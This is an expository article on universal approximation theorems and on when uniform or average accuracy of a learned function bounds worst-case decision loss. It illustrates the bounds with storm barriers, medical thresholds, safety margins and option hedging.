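# Uniform approximation accuracy and worst-case decision loss in learned function approximators

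## What do approximation theorems promise, and what does a decision need?

Approximation theory studies how closely simple functions, such as polynomials, can match complicated ones. In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can match any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as one likes. From the late 1980s mathematicians proved similar results, called universal approximation theorems, for neural networks. Anyone who uses a fitted formula in place of a function that is unknown or too slow to compute depends on a close match being possible.

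An engineer or investor often uses the formula to choose an action, by computing the predicted payoff of each option and taking the one with the highest. They need to know how much they could lose by choosing wrongly, but the theorems concern the distance between two functions. Whether a small distance keeps that loss small depends partly on how distance is measured. The choice of measure matters most when a few rare inputs account for most of the possible loss.

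### Errors and losses

Suppose the operator of a storm-surge barrier sees a forecast x of the surge, in metres, and either closes the barrier or leaves it open. Closing costs 1 million euros in delayed shipping, whatever the surge. Leaving it open costs nothing at low surges, but at 4 metres the flood damage is 10 million. The operator does not know the damage curve and relies on a formula fitted to past storms, which gives a damage of 0.5 million at 4 metres.

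| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Function approximator | A fitted formula, such as a polynomial or a neural network, in place of an unknown or expensive function | The formula for flood damage |
| Compact set | In ordinary space, a region that is bounded and contains its boundary | Surges from 0 to 5 metres, both ends included |
| Uniform error (sup norm) | The largest absolute error over all inputs in a stated region | At least 9.5 million, the error at 4 metres |
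| Average error (L^p error) | The p-th root of the mean of the absolute error raised to the power p, under a stated input distribution | 0.0095 million for p = 1, if one storm in a thousand reaches 4 metres and the formula is exact for the others |
| Payoff | The value u(x, a) of taking action a at input x | u(4, open) = −10 million |
| Decision loss (regret) | The true payoff of the best action minus the true payoff of the action one picks with the approximator | At 4 metres the operator leaves the barrier open and loses −1 − (−10) = 9 million |
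| Worst-case decision loss | The largest decision loss over all inputs, or over all input distributions, under consideration | At least 9 million over surges from 0 to 5 metres |

Here f is the true function, f̂ the approximator, e = f̂ − f the error, and ε a bound on the error's absolute value. The true payoff is u(x, a), and the learned payoff is û(x, a). If â is the action with the highest learned payoff at x, the decision loss at x is the maximum of u(x, a) over all actions a, minus u(x, â).

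The barrier formula has a uniform error of at least 9.5 million euros and a mean absolute error of 9,500 euros. With p = 2, the average error is about 0.3 million, because squaring gives the one large error more weight in the mean over a thousand storms. A sizeable error can also cost nothing. If the formula had predicted 0.8 million in damage at 2 metres when the true figure was zero, the operator would still have made the correct decision to leave the barrier open.

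The appropriate measure of error depends on the use. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, recommends the uniform distance when a network must perform well on every input in a compact set, and the average distance when inputs arrive at random and only average performance matters. A uniform error below ε keeps the average error below ε under every input distribution on the region, but a small average error does not guarantee a small uniform error, as the barrier shows. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, therefore calls the uniform norm very strong.

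### The theorems and their conditions

Weierstrass's theorem applies to any function f of one variable that is continuous on an interval [a, b]. For every ε > 0, some polynomial p satisfies |f(x) − p(x)| < ε for every x in the interval. Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, sketches a proof that replaces each value of f with a weighted average of nearby values, using a polynomial with a sharp peak at zero as the weights. The result is a polynomial that converges to f as the peak narrows.

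Continuity rules out jumps. Hornik gives the example of a function that equals 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Any continuous function has a uniform error of at least 1/2 against it, because near the jump it cannot be close to both values. The average error, however, can be made arbitrarily small. Sutherland's lecture notes, *Universal Approximation* (2025), replace the same jump with a narrow ramp. Errors then occur only for inputs on the ramp, and the probability of such an input shrinks to zero as the ramp narrows, whatever the input distribution.

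The interval must also be bounded and contain its endpoints. The function 1/x is continuous on 0 < x ≤ 1, but it grows without limit near 0 while every polynomial stays bounded there, so the uniform error of any polynomial approximation is infinite. Approximation over the whole real line requires different theorems.

Marshall Stone later extended the result from polynomials to other families of functions, and from intervals to any compact set X. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem concerns a subalgebra A of the continuous functions on X, which is a set of such functions that contains all sums, products and constant multiples of its members. A separates points if, for any two different inputs, some function in A takes different values at them. If A separates points and contains the constants, then A is dense in the continuous functions, meaning that for every continuous f and every ε > 0, some member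 of A lies within uniform error ε of f.

Small examples show what each hypothesis is for:

- Polynomials in x² on [−1, 1] form a subalgebra with constants, but they take the same value at 1 and at −1. None of them comes closer than 1 to the function f(x) = x.
- Polynomials that vanish at 0 separate the points of [0, 1] and have no constants among them. All of them miss the constant function 1 by at least 1, at x = 0.
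- Straight lines a + bx contain the constants and separate points, but the product of two lines is generally a parabola. On [0, 1] the best line for |x − 1/2| is the constant 1/4, with a uniform error of 1/4.

Hutter's proof sketch also shows why products matter. Products make it possible to build polynomials that approximate the square root, and therefore the absolute value |t| = √(t²) and the maximum and minimum of two functions. Because A separates points and contains constants, some member of A agrees with f at any two given inputs. Taking minima of these members gives functions that are nowhere far above f, and taking maxima of those minima gives a function that is also nowhere far below it. Compactness ensures that finitely many inputs suffice.

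A neural network with one hidden layer computes

f̂(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_rσ(w_r·x + b_r),

where x is a vector of inputs, σ is a fixed function of one variable (the activation function), r is the number of hidden units, and training sets the weights w and c and the thresholds b. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that such sums are dense, in the uniform norm, in the continuous functions on the n-dimensional unit cube, provided that σ is continuous and sigmoidal, which means that it tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. He placed no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

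Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. If the networks were not dense, a result from functional analysis implies that there would be a nonzero signed measure, which assigns positive and negative weight to parts of the cube, under which every hidden unit integrates to zero. Cybenko makes a unit steeper until it approaches a step, equal to 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, and concludes that the total weight on each side of any plane is zero. Only the zero measure has this property, which contradicts the assumption that the measure is nonzero. The proof shows that a good network exists but doesn't show how to construct one.

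Hornik showed that σ does not have to be sigmoidal. For uniform error on any compact set, σ only has to be continuous, bounded and not constant. For average error, it does not have to be continuous either, and the inputs can range over all of space under any fixed probability distribution.

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, for a locally bounded, piecewise continuous σ, networks with one hidden layer are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set if and only if σ is not a polynomial. This result covers the rectified linear unit max(0, t), which Hornik's does not because the unit is unbounded. The "only if" half holds because, if σ is a polynomial of degree k, every sum of units is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many units one adds. For the "if" half,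 when σ is smooth, the difference between two units with almost equal weights, divided by the difference in weight, approximates a derivative, and repeated derivatives of this kind yield every power of x. Networks can therefore approximate polynomials, which by Weierstrass's theorem can approximate any continuous function on a compact set.

The thresholds b are needed too. Without them, networks built on σ(t) = sin t can represent only odd functions, those with f(−x) = −f(x), so they cannot approximate cos x on [−1, 1].

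The condition is even weaker for deeper networks, because stacking polynomial layers raises the polynomial's degree. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) state in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* that a broad class of feedforward designs, including those with attention layers, is universal if and only if it contains at least one nonlinearity that is not affine (a linear map plus a constant).

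### Accuracy first, size second

In all these theorems, we choose the accuracy ε first, and the size of the polynomial or network then depends on ε. For example, suppose we want to approximate f(x) = |x − 1/2| on [0, 1]. This is the payoff of the better of two bets, one paying x − 1/2 and the other 1/2 − x. The function has a kink at 1/2, where the better bet changes.

In 1912 Sergei Bernstein gave an explicit recipe for Weierstrass's polynomials. The polynomial of degree n is

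B_n(x) = Σ f(k/n) · C(n, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(n−k), with k running from 0 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. It has a reading in terms of coins. Toss a coin n times with probability x of heads, evaluate f at the share of heads, and B_n(x) is the mean result. At x = 1/2 the true value is f(1/2) = 0, but the share of heads is rarely exactly one half, so B_n(1/2) is the mean distance of that share from 1/2. For even n this equals C(n, n/2)/2^(n+1), or roughly 1/√(2πn).

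The error of the Bernstein polynomial B_n at 1/2 is 0.0398 at degree 100 and 0.0040 at degree 10,000. These are also the uniform errors over the whole interval, because the slope of B_n never exceeds 1 in size and so the gap between B_n and f is widest at the kink. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times the degree, and an error of 0.001 would take a degree of about 160,000.

Other methods approximate the same function more accurately. The error of the best polynomial of degree n falls in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. Sutherland constructs a network of step-shaped units that needs about M/ε units for an error of ε when the function's slope is at most M. Here that means 25 units for an error of 0.04 and 250 for 0.004. But the error tolerance is still chosen first, and the degree or number of units is then chosen to meet it. Pinkus points out that with a fixed number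 of hidden units, the error over any reasonable set of functions generally has a lower bound, as it does for polynomials of fixed degree.

The size can become prohibitive with more input variables. Kratsios and colleagues report that the size of a Bernstein approximation in d variables grows like ε^(−2d), so with five variables a tenfold gain in accuracy multiplies the size by 10^10. The underlying difficulty is the volume to be covered. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 needs 100 points on the unit interval and 10^10 points in the five-dimensional cube (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, *Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Sutherland notes that exponential growth is unavoidable if the network must be able to match *arbitrary* continuous functions.

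General bounds are a poor forecast of the network size that any one function requires, which can be far smaller. For the task of finding all shortest paths in a graph with k vertices, Kratsios and colleagues compare the general-purpose bound, which grows like ε^(−ck²) for some constant c, with a network that copies the steps of a known algorithm. For a given graph size, that network's parameter count grows only like the logarithm of 1/ε.

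### What the theorems leave open

The theorems guarantee accuracy only on the compact set the user chooses, which may not contain the inputs that matter. Even inside that set, being correct nearly everywhere may not be good enough. Cybenko also considered classification, where the target function jumps between categories and uniform approximation is impossible. He showed that some network classifies correctly outside a set of arbitrarily small volume, but observed that this does not guarantee where the misclassified points lie. For the barrier operator, misjudging a small volume of surges around 1 metre has very different consequences from misjudging the same volume around 4 metres.

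Practitioners usually train networks to reduce mean squared error, which Hornik calls the most popular average measure, and then may cite a theorem about uniform error to support the result. The theorem establishes only that *some* network has a small uniform error. The trained network may not be that network, and its small mean squared error does not rule out large errors on rare inputs.

The theorems also do not cover the search for the right weights. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper does not concern learning, and Hutter calls representation necessary but not sufficient for learnability. Sutherland notes that finding the best weights is NP-hard in general, even for a single rectified linear unit under squared loss, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected. There is also a statistical obstacle, since a finite sample leaves the function undetermined between the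 data points. Universal approximation theorems address only the first of three issues that Zhao (2026) separates in *From Approximation to Emergence*: approximation (what a network can represent), optimisation (whether training reaches a useful solution) and generalisation (whether the solution performs well beyond the sample).

Finally, how much loss an error causes depends on the decision problem. Sutherland proves that if a loss changes by at most M for each unit of change in the prediction, then two functions within uniform distance ε of each other differ in expected loss by at most Mε. The approximation theorems let one make ε small, but they don't determine M. An ε of 0.01 is excellent if M is 1 but useless if M is 10,000. If the loss jumps at some threshold, no finite M exists.

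### The dispute over what universality implies

Some people draw from these results the much larger conclusion that a large enough network can perform any task in which competent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) attributes this inference to "connectionists" without naming one. The early literature did encourage it. Hornik proved that suitable networks exist, but his abstract says that networks can *learn* continuous mappings, and he concluded that the multilayer architecture gives networks the potential of being "universal learning machines".

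The inference is sound as a claim about representation. Sutherland, who mocks the slogan "Neural networks can do anything!!", grants that some network approximates the next bit of a very smart human's response to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. The theorem applies because there are only finitely many such texts, and a finite set is compact and every function on it is continuous. But the network would be enormous, and Sutherland points out that a very large decision tree could do the same.

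Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem is limited in three ways. It is an existence result, so it does not guarantee that training on finite data will find the parameters. It applies to fixed functions on compact domains, whereas the domains of natural systems are open and shifting. It also assumes that the target exists as a stable mapping, which they doubt for the complex systems that produce intelligent behaviour.

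Their point about existence is correct, and the original theorems support it. The objection about domains applies where inputs have no upper limit or where the relevant inputs change after fitting. It applies less to text of bounded length.

The doubt about stable mappings is the most contestable of the three, because it rests on non-ergodicity. A process is non-ergodic when the average along one long history differs from the average across many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble, due to the physicist Ole Peters, that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The mean factor is 1.05 a round, yet over time almost every player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. The rule that determines a player's next wealth from their current wealth and the outcome of the round never changes, and a small network could represent it over a bounded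 range. So non-ergodicity alone does not remove the target function. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which in their view lack recurrent patterns. That empirical claim needs evidence from outside approximation theory.

The two camps disagree less about the theorem itself than the titles and slogans suggest. Landgrebe and Smith concede that it shows representational capacity is not the bottleneck. Their restrictions show that general competence does not follow from the theorem, but do not support the paper's larger thesis that artificial general intelligence is impossible, because a theorem that does not cover training cannot show that training will fail. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that approximation power is "a baseline rather than a differentiator". Polynomials, decision trees and nearly all neural networks have it, so it gives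 no reason to trust one of them over another with a particular decision.

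## When does uniform accuracy guarantee a good decision?

If a learned payoff û is within ε of the true payoff u for every input and action, then always choosing the action with the highest learned payoff loses at most 2ε on any input, compared with the best action.

### At most twice the error

Fix an input x. Let a* be the action with the highest true payoff and â the action with the highest learned payoff. Then:

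- u(x, a*) ≤ û(x, a*) + ε, because û is accurate at a*.
- û(x, a*) ≤ û(x, â), because â has the highest learned payoff.
- û(x, â) ≤ u(x, â) + ε, because û is accurate at â.

Together these give u(x, a*) − u(x, â) ≤ 2ε. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) uses the same argument for programs that learn by trial and error how valuable each situation is and then pick the action with the best score.

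The bound holds at every input, so it also holds on average under any distribution of inputs, including one unlike the training data or one chosen by an adversary. A small average error bounds only the average loss, and only under the distribution used to measure the error. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) considers a rule that estimates the probability that an input belongs to a class and assigns it to the class if the estimate is at least 1/2. The rule's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most twice the mean absolute error of the estimate. A bound on the average can still allow a large loss in a single case. For the storm-surge barrier, the damage formula's mean loss was only 9,000 euros per storm, but all of it came from the one storm in a thousand that cost 9 million.

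The factor of two arises because the errors on two options can add up. Atanasov, Mallmann-Trenn and Seven (2025), in *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty*, study a diner who picks the restaurant with the highest average rating. The diner's loss is at most the amount by which the ratings undervalue the best restaurant plus the amount by which they overvalue the chosen one. If the best restaurant deserves 4.5 stars but is rated 4.3, and a rival deserves 4.2 but is rated 4.4, the diner picks the rival and loses 0.3 stars, within the bound of 0.4. In symbols, with e = û − u, the loss at x is at most e(x, â) − e(x, a*).

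Atanasov and colleagues use this to bound the expected loss when every restaurant has the same number of ratings. With ten restaurants, a five-star scale and 100 ratings each, the expected loss is at most 0.86 stars, however the true ratings are distributed. No other rule improves the worst-case expected loss by more than a constant factor.

If one of the payoffs is known exactly, one of the two errors disappears. The barrier operator knows that closing costs 1 million euros, so a damage formula accurate to within 0.2 million at every surge would limit the loss to 0.2 million instead of 0.4 million.

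In general, the factor of two cannot be improved. Suppose two actions have true payoffs of 2ε and 0, and û estimates both as ε. Both errors are within the limit, but choosing the second action gives a loss of exactly 2ε. Someone who knows only û and ε cannot tell which action is better, because the true payoffs could also be 0 and 2ε. Choosing by coin toss reduces the expected loss to ε, though the loss on any single toss can still be 2ε.

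When there are many possible actions, a search may not find the one with the highest learned payoff. If it finds an action whose learned payoff is within η of the highest, the second line of the proof becomes û(x, a*) ≤ û(x, â) + η, and the loss is at most 2ε + η. *Approximations of Semicontinuous Functions with Applications to Stochastic Optimization and Statistical Estimation* (2017) contains a more general result that also allows the two functions to have different domains. In practice, there is little point in making η much smaller than ε.

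### When the margin is large

The loss is often zero. If the margin at an input, the gap in true payoff between the best and second-best actions, exceeds 2ε, then â must be the best action, because any other action would lose more than the bound allows. For the barrier, a margin above ε is enough because only one payoff is uncertain. With a formula accurate to within 0.2 million, the operator can choose wrongly only at surges that would cause between 0.8 and 1.2 million in damage. At 4 metres, where the damage would be 10 million, the operator will choose correctly.

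Very small margins are also harmless, because confusing two almost equal actions loses almost no value. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that the damage comes from intermediate margins, where the margin is about as large as the error and neither is small.

The average loss therefore depends on how often inputs have small margins. Suppose the probability of a margin of t or less is at most C·t^α, for some constants C and α. A larger α means small margins are rarer, and α = 0 is equivalent to no assumption. A loss can occur only where the margin is at most 2ε, and the loss there is at most 2ε, so the average loss is at most C·(2ε)^(1+α). Audibert and Tsybakov used this argument for classifiers. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the same rate for rules that choose actions,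 and Kolomeytsev constructs examples in which the exponent cannot be improved.

The two bets from the discussion of Bernstein polynomials pay x − 1/2 and 1/2 − x, so the margin between them is |2x − 1|. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the margin is at most t with probability t, so C and α are both 1. An error of ε = 0.01 can cause a loss of 0.02 at a single input, but the average loss is at most 0.0004. A direct calculation lowers this bound to 0.0002, because most mistakes cause a loss smaller than 0.02.

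Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, find the same quadratic behaviour in linear programmes, which minimise a linear cost subject to linear constraints. An error of size ε in the predicted costs changes the decision only for inputs within about ε of a boundary between two decisions, and each change raises the cost by about ε. They tested this on feasible regions shaped like a triangle, a pentagon and a cube by shifting the costs by a known amount and solving again. The average loss grew as ε to a power between 1.980 and 2.016, compared with the predicted 2.

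For a battery that buys and sells electricity over 24 hours at Californian prices, concentrating simulated price scenarios where the uncertainty could change the decision reduced the loss by 30.8% compared with spreading the same number of scenarios evenly.

These faster rates apply to average loss, and only when inputs don't cluster near a boundary. If every x in the betting example lay just below 0.51, the average loss could be almost 0.02, a hundred times the earlier figure. The 2ε bound would still hold, so it is the appropriate bound, rather than the quadratic one, when inputs may be unusual or adversarial.

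When actions vary continuously, as with the setting of a valve, there is usually no margin between the best action and the next best. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) replaces the margin with the rate at which the payoff falls away from the best action. If the payoff falls by at least g·d² at a distance d, the 2ε bound implies that the chosen action is at most √(2ε/g) from the best one. This distance is 0.14 for ε = 0.01 and g = 1. The chosen setting can be far from the best one even when their payoffs are nearly the same.

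A faster rate is possible if the error e also changes by at most Λ per unit of action. The loss is then at most Λ·d and at least g·d², so d is at most Λ/g and the loss is at most Λ²/g. Uniform accuracy does not imply such a bound, because an error can be small everywhere and still change sharply between nearby actions.

### From predicted outcomes to payoffs

Many models predict an outcome, such as a price or a probability, from which the user calculates payoffs. Suppose each prediction is within ε of the true outcome, and the payoff of every action changes by at most L per unit change in the outcome. The calculated payoffs are then within Lε of the true ones, so the loss is at most 2Lε by the earlier proof. *Smoothed Online Combinatorial Optimization Using Imperfect Predictions* (2022) proves a version for planning several steps ahead, in which the loss is at most 2L times the sum of the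 prediction errors.

The constant L measures how bad a wrong decision can be. Suppose a model predicts the probability that a patient has a disease, and is always accurate to within 0.01. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 1 unit, and leaving a sick patient untreated incurs a loss of K units. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) analyses threshold decisions of this kind, in which L is the larger of the two losses.

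| | Minor illness, K = 1 | Fatal illness, K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 10,000 |
| Probability above which treatment is better | 0.5 | About 0.0001 |
| True probability for one patient | 0.509 | 0.01 |
| Predicted probability | 0.499 | 0 |
| Expected cost without treatment | 0.509 | 100 |
| Expected cost with treatment | 0.491 | 0.99 |
| Loss from following the prediction | 0.018 | About 99 |
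| Bound 2Lε | 0.02 | 200 |

In both columns the prediction is wrong by 0.01 and the doctor withholds treatment. This hardly matters for the minor illness. For the fatal one, the error is a hundred times the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so the doctor cannot use the prediction to tell patients who need treatment from those who do not. The doctor would do better to ignore the prediction and treat everyone, since the loss would then never exceed 1 unit per patient.

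To bring the bound for the fatal illness down to 0.02, the model would have to be accurate to within one in a million. Approximation theorems allow this in principle, but the approximator can have to be extremely large. For example, the Bernstein polynomial for |x − 1/2| would need a degree of about 160 billion.

### What counts as small

Whether an error of ε can change the chosen action depends on how much the actions' payoffs differ, not on the payoff's overall size. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from the Atari game Seaquest. In a trained network, the average value of a game state was about 15, and the average gap between the best and second-best actions was roughly 0.04. An error of 0.1 would be less than 1% of the state's value but two and a half times the gap. To guarantee the right action at a state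 with an average gap, ε would have to be below 0.02, or about 0.13% of the state's value.

Wang and colleagues note that small amounts of noise can reorder the actions. To address this, they used a network with two branches, one for the value of the state and one for the advantage of each action over the others. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) instead changed the learning rule to widen the gaps between action values, and reported much better performance.

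The bound is also informative only when it is smaller than the gap between the best and worst payoffs. If the best and worst actions differ by 5 units, no choice can lose more than 5, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 2ε = 8 adds nothing.

A large ε doesn't always lead to bad decisions. An error that is the same for every action cancels in e(x, â) − e(x, a*), so a formula that overstates every payoff by a million euros still picks the best action. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a similar point about reward models, which are networks trained to predict how good an output is. A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still have an arbitrarily large mean squared error. It can also have a small squared error and rank many pairs incorrectly. Uniform accuracy is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a good decision,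 and choosing between actions depends on accuracy about the differences between their payoffs.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee rests on four premises:

- The error bound covers every input one meets.
- It covers every action one considers.
- One makes the decision once.
- The payoff is the quantity approximated, or depends on it smoothly.

Suppose the barrier formula is accurate to within 0.2 million euros for surges of up to 5 metres, and a surge of 6 metres arrives. The bound does not apply to that surge, so the error could be any size. Even within the region a bound covers, people often assume a value of ε without having established it. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) derives uniform bounds for networks that stand in for functions that are slow to evaluate, using the training error and how densely the samples cover the region.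 But it does not verify that trained networks meet the conditions these bounds require. The errors are known only at the sample points, and limits on how sharply a network can bend between them are rarely available.

Actions need the same coverage. Suppose the operator can also close the barrier halfway, an option with no past data. The formula predicts a cost of 0.1 million at 4 metres, but the true cost is 3 million. The operator picks this option because of the error and loses 2 million compared with closing fully. The risk grows with the number of options. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies systems that draw N responses from a language model and keep the one a reward model scores highest. When N is large, the draw includes rare responses, and in the paper's worst-case constructions, the reward model's errors fall on these responses.

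Penalising uncertainty allows a weaker premise. Suppose the error of û for each action a is at most a known width w(a), and one picks the action with the highest û(x, a) − w(a). This quantity never exceeds the true payoff, and at the best action a* it falls short by at most 2w(a*). The loss is therefore at most 2w(a*), which depends only on the uncertainty about the best action. The half-closed barrier would no longer look attractive, because its w would be large. *Optimization over Continuous and Multi-dimensional Decisions with Observational Data* (2018) uses a statistical version of this rule and gives an example in which, as the data grow, the rule's expected loss becomes far smaller than that of simply trusting the predictions. The method still needs widths that do bound the error. If w is too small for an unfamiliar action, the original problem returns.

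The premise of a single decision fails when one choice limits later ones. For example, a battery owner who sells all the stored energy at 5 p.m., based on an accurate estimate of that hour's profit, has nothing left to sell when the price triples at 8 p.m. The estimate left out the value of waiting. Including it would have required estimates of later prices and choices, and errors in those can carry over into earlier decisions. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* observes that such errors can make an action look best even when its true payoff is far below that of the best one.

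Finally, the bound applies only to the payoff that û approximates. An accurate formula for insured damage does not bound the loss of life. If the payoff depends on a predicted outcome, it must also vary smoothly with that outcome. Suppose a dyke overflows at exactly 4 metres. A forecast of 3.995 metres for a surge of 4.005 is wrong by only a centimetre, but it can lead to a prediction of no damage when the actual damage is 10 million euros.

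## How can a decision go wrong although every prediction is close?

The 2ε bound applies when someone approximates the payoff of each action and then picks the action with the highest learned payoff. People also train networks to output the action itself, or use approximators to check a design against a safety limit, calculate a slope, or estimate the probability of failure by counting predicted failures. In these uses the loss can be far larger than 2ε, even if no prediction is off by more than ε.

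### Decision rules that jump

Suppose a boat has to pass a rock in a channel 20 metres wide. The rock lies x metres right of centre and the boat passes a metres right of centre, where both x and a can range from −10 to 10. The payoff is the clearance |a − x|. The boat should keep to the edge farther from the rock, which is a = −10 when the rock is right of centre and a = 10 when it is left of centre. The clearance is then at least 10 metres. The best rule jumps from a = 10 to a = −10 as the rock's position crosses the centre from left to right.

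Suppose an engineer trains a network to compute a directly from x. If its units are continuous, the network is a continuous function h, and it steers the boat into the rock for some x. At x = −10, h(x) − x is at least 0, because the boat cannot pass further left than −10. At x = 10, it is likewise at most 0. Since h(x) − x is continuous, it must equal 0 for some x from −10 to 10, and there h(x) = x. More units or more training cannot prevent this, because the argument relies only on continuity.

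The approximation theorems for uniform error do not apply to this rule, because any continuous approximation has a worst-case error of at least half the height of the jump, here 10 metres. The average error can still be small. Suppose h agrees with the best rule except when the rock is within 0.1 metres of the centre, where h falls steadily from 10 to −10. If the rock is equally likely to be anywhere, the mean absolute error is 5 centimetres. But the boat passes within 5 metres of the rock on about one trip in 200.

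The theorems cover the payoff |a − x| because it is continuous. If the learned payoff is accurate to within 1 metre, the position with the highest learned payoff has a clearance of at least 8 metres. The network could also learn a continuous score, such as the clearance on the left minus the clearance on the right, with the boat going left whenever the score is positive. If the score is accurate to within 1 metre, the boat picks the wrong side only when the two clearances differ by at most 1 metre. In both cases the network only has to approximate a continuous function, because an exact comparison produces the jump in the decision.

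Kinks cause a milder version of the problem. In *Determination of Bond Wire Failure Probabilities in Microelectronic Packages*, Casper, Römer and Schöps (2016) study the thin wires that connect a chip to its package. The package fails if its hottest wire gets too hot. The highest wire temperature has a kink wherever a different wire becomes the hottest, which makes it hard to approximate with polynomials. Casper and colleagues therefore approximate each wire's temperature separately and add up the wires' failure probabilities, which gives an upper limit on the probability that any wire fails.

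### Safety limits

In the chip study, a wire fails if its temperature exceeds 523 kelvin (K) at any time. Simulating the temperature is slow, so engineers often use a surrogate, a faster approximator of the simulation. Suppose a surrogate predicts the peak temperature of every design to within 2 K, and each extra micrometre of thickness makes a wire 20 K cooler. A designer who wants the thinnest safe wire will choose one with a predicted peak of exactly 523 K. Its true peak could be anywhere from 521 to 525 K.

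A wire picked at random would rarely be this close to the limit, but minimising cost pushes the design right up to it. Making the wire slightly thinner saves a little metal, but destroys the chip if the wire crosses the limit. The 2Lε bound does not help, because the payoff drops abruptly at the limit and no finite L can describe a jump.

The remedy is a safety margin of at least ε. If the designer accepts only wires with a predicted peak of 521 K or less, the true peak is at most 523 K. This margin can rule out some safe wires, but any wire with a true peak of 519 K or less has a predicted peak of at most 521 K, so the designer can still choose it. The chosen wire is therefore at most 0.2 micrometres thicker than the thinnest wire that is truly safe. If an extra micrometre lowered the temperature by only 0.5 K, the difference could be up to 8 micrometres. In general, a margin of ε keeps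 every design that is safe by at least 2ε. If no design is safe by that much, the margin may rule out every design.

The designer also needs to know ε. *Yield Optimization based on Adaptive Newton-Monte Carlo and Polynomial Surrogates* (2019) sets a safety factor by running both the surrogate and the original model on a small random sample. This takes little computation, but the largest error in the sample can be well below the largest error overall, so a margin based on it may be too small. The designer can rule this out only with a proved error bound.

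A margin helps little when the predicted quantity itself jumps. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) notes that most surrogate methods need the true model to return continuous and smooth values, which simulations of complicated phenomena may not do. If a wire's peak temperature jumped from 500 to 540 K at some thickness, any continuous surrogate would be wrong by at least 20 K near the jump. The designer would need a margin of 20 K, or a separate surrogate for each side of the jump.

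### Slopes

An approximator can be uniformly accurate and still have large errors in its slope. The error e(x) = ε·sin(x/ε²) is never larger than ε, but its slope, cos(x/ε²)/ε, reaches 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

This matters to a bank that sells call options, which give the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price. To offset its risk, the bank holds some of the shares. The right number of shares per option lies between 0 and 1 and equals the slope of the option's price with respect to the share price. Suppose the bank's learned option price is off by 0.01·sin(50x) euros when the share costs x euros. The price is then accurate to within 1 cent, but the slope can be wrong by 0.5. For 100,000 options, the pricing error is at most 1,000 euros, but the bank may hold 50,000 shares too many. If the share price falls by 1 euro, those extra shares lose 50,000 euros. With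 the faster ripple ε·sin(x/ε²) and the same accuracy of 1 cent, the bank could be wrong by 100 shares per option.

Slope errors can also make a search for the best action fail. Suppose the true payoff is −a², which is highest at a = 0, and the learned payoff adds the ripple ε·sin(a/ε²) with ε = 0.01. The action with the highest learned payoff loses at most 0.02. But many search methods move uphill in small steps. Near a = 1 the true slope is −2 and the ripple's slope reaches 100, so the learned payoff has a local peak about every 0.0006. A search that starts at a = 1 stops at a nearby peak, where the loss is about 1.

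If the learned slope were accurate to within 0.01 everywhere, the search could stop only where the true slope was at most 0.01 in size. That means |a| ≤ 0.005, so the loss would be at most 0.000025.

Approximators with accurate slopes exist, and for polynomials this follows from Weierstrass's theorem. If f has a continuous derivative on [a, b], then for any ε > 0 some polynomial q is within ε of that derivative. The polynomial p that has derivative q and equals f at a then has a slope within ε of the slope of f, and its values are within ε·(b − a) of those of f.

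Hornik proved a similar result for neural networks on compact sets, with bounded, non-constant and sufficiently smooth activation functions. *Universal Approximation Results for Neural Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Function* (Neufeld and Schmocker, 2024) proves it for activation functions that are k times continuously differentiable, do not grow too fast and are not polynomials. On a bounded region, some network with one hidden layer matches a function and all its derivatives up to order k to within ε, if the function and these derivatives are bounded and continuous. On an unbounded region, the error may grow with distance from the origin. The rectified linear unit max(0, t) does not meet the paper's condition for matching slopes (k = 1) because it has a kink at 0.

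The function being approximated must be smooth too. On the day a call option expires, its value is max(0, x − K), where x is the share price and K is the agreed price. The slope, which gives the number of shares to hold, jumps from 0 to 1 at x = K. Any approximator with a continuous slope therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1/2 share near K.

A network trained only on prices may still have inaccurate slopes, so it makes sense to test its slopes as well as its prices, and to include slopes in the training data if the simulation can supply them.

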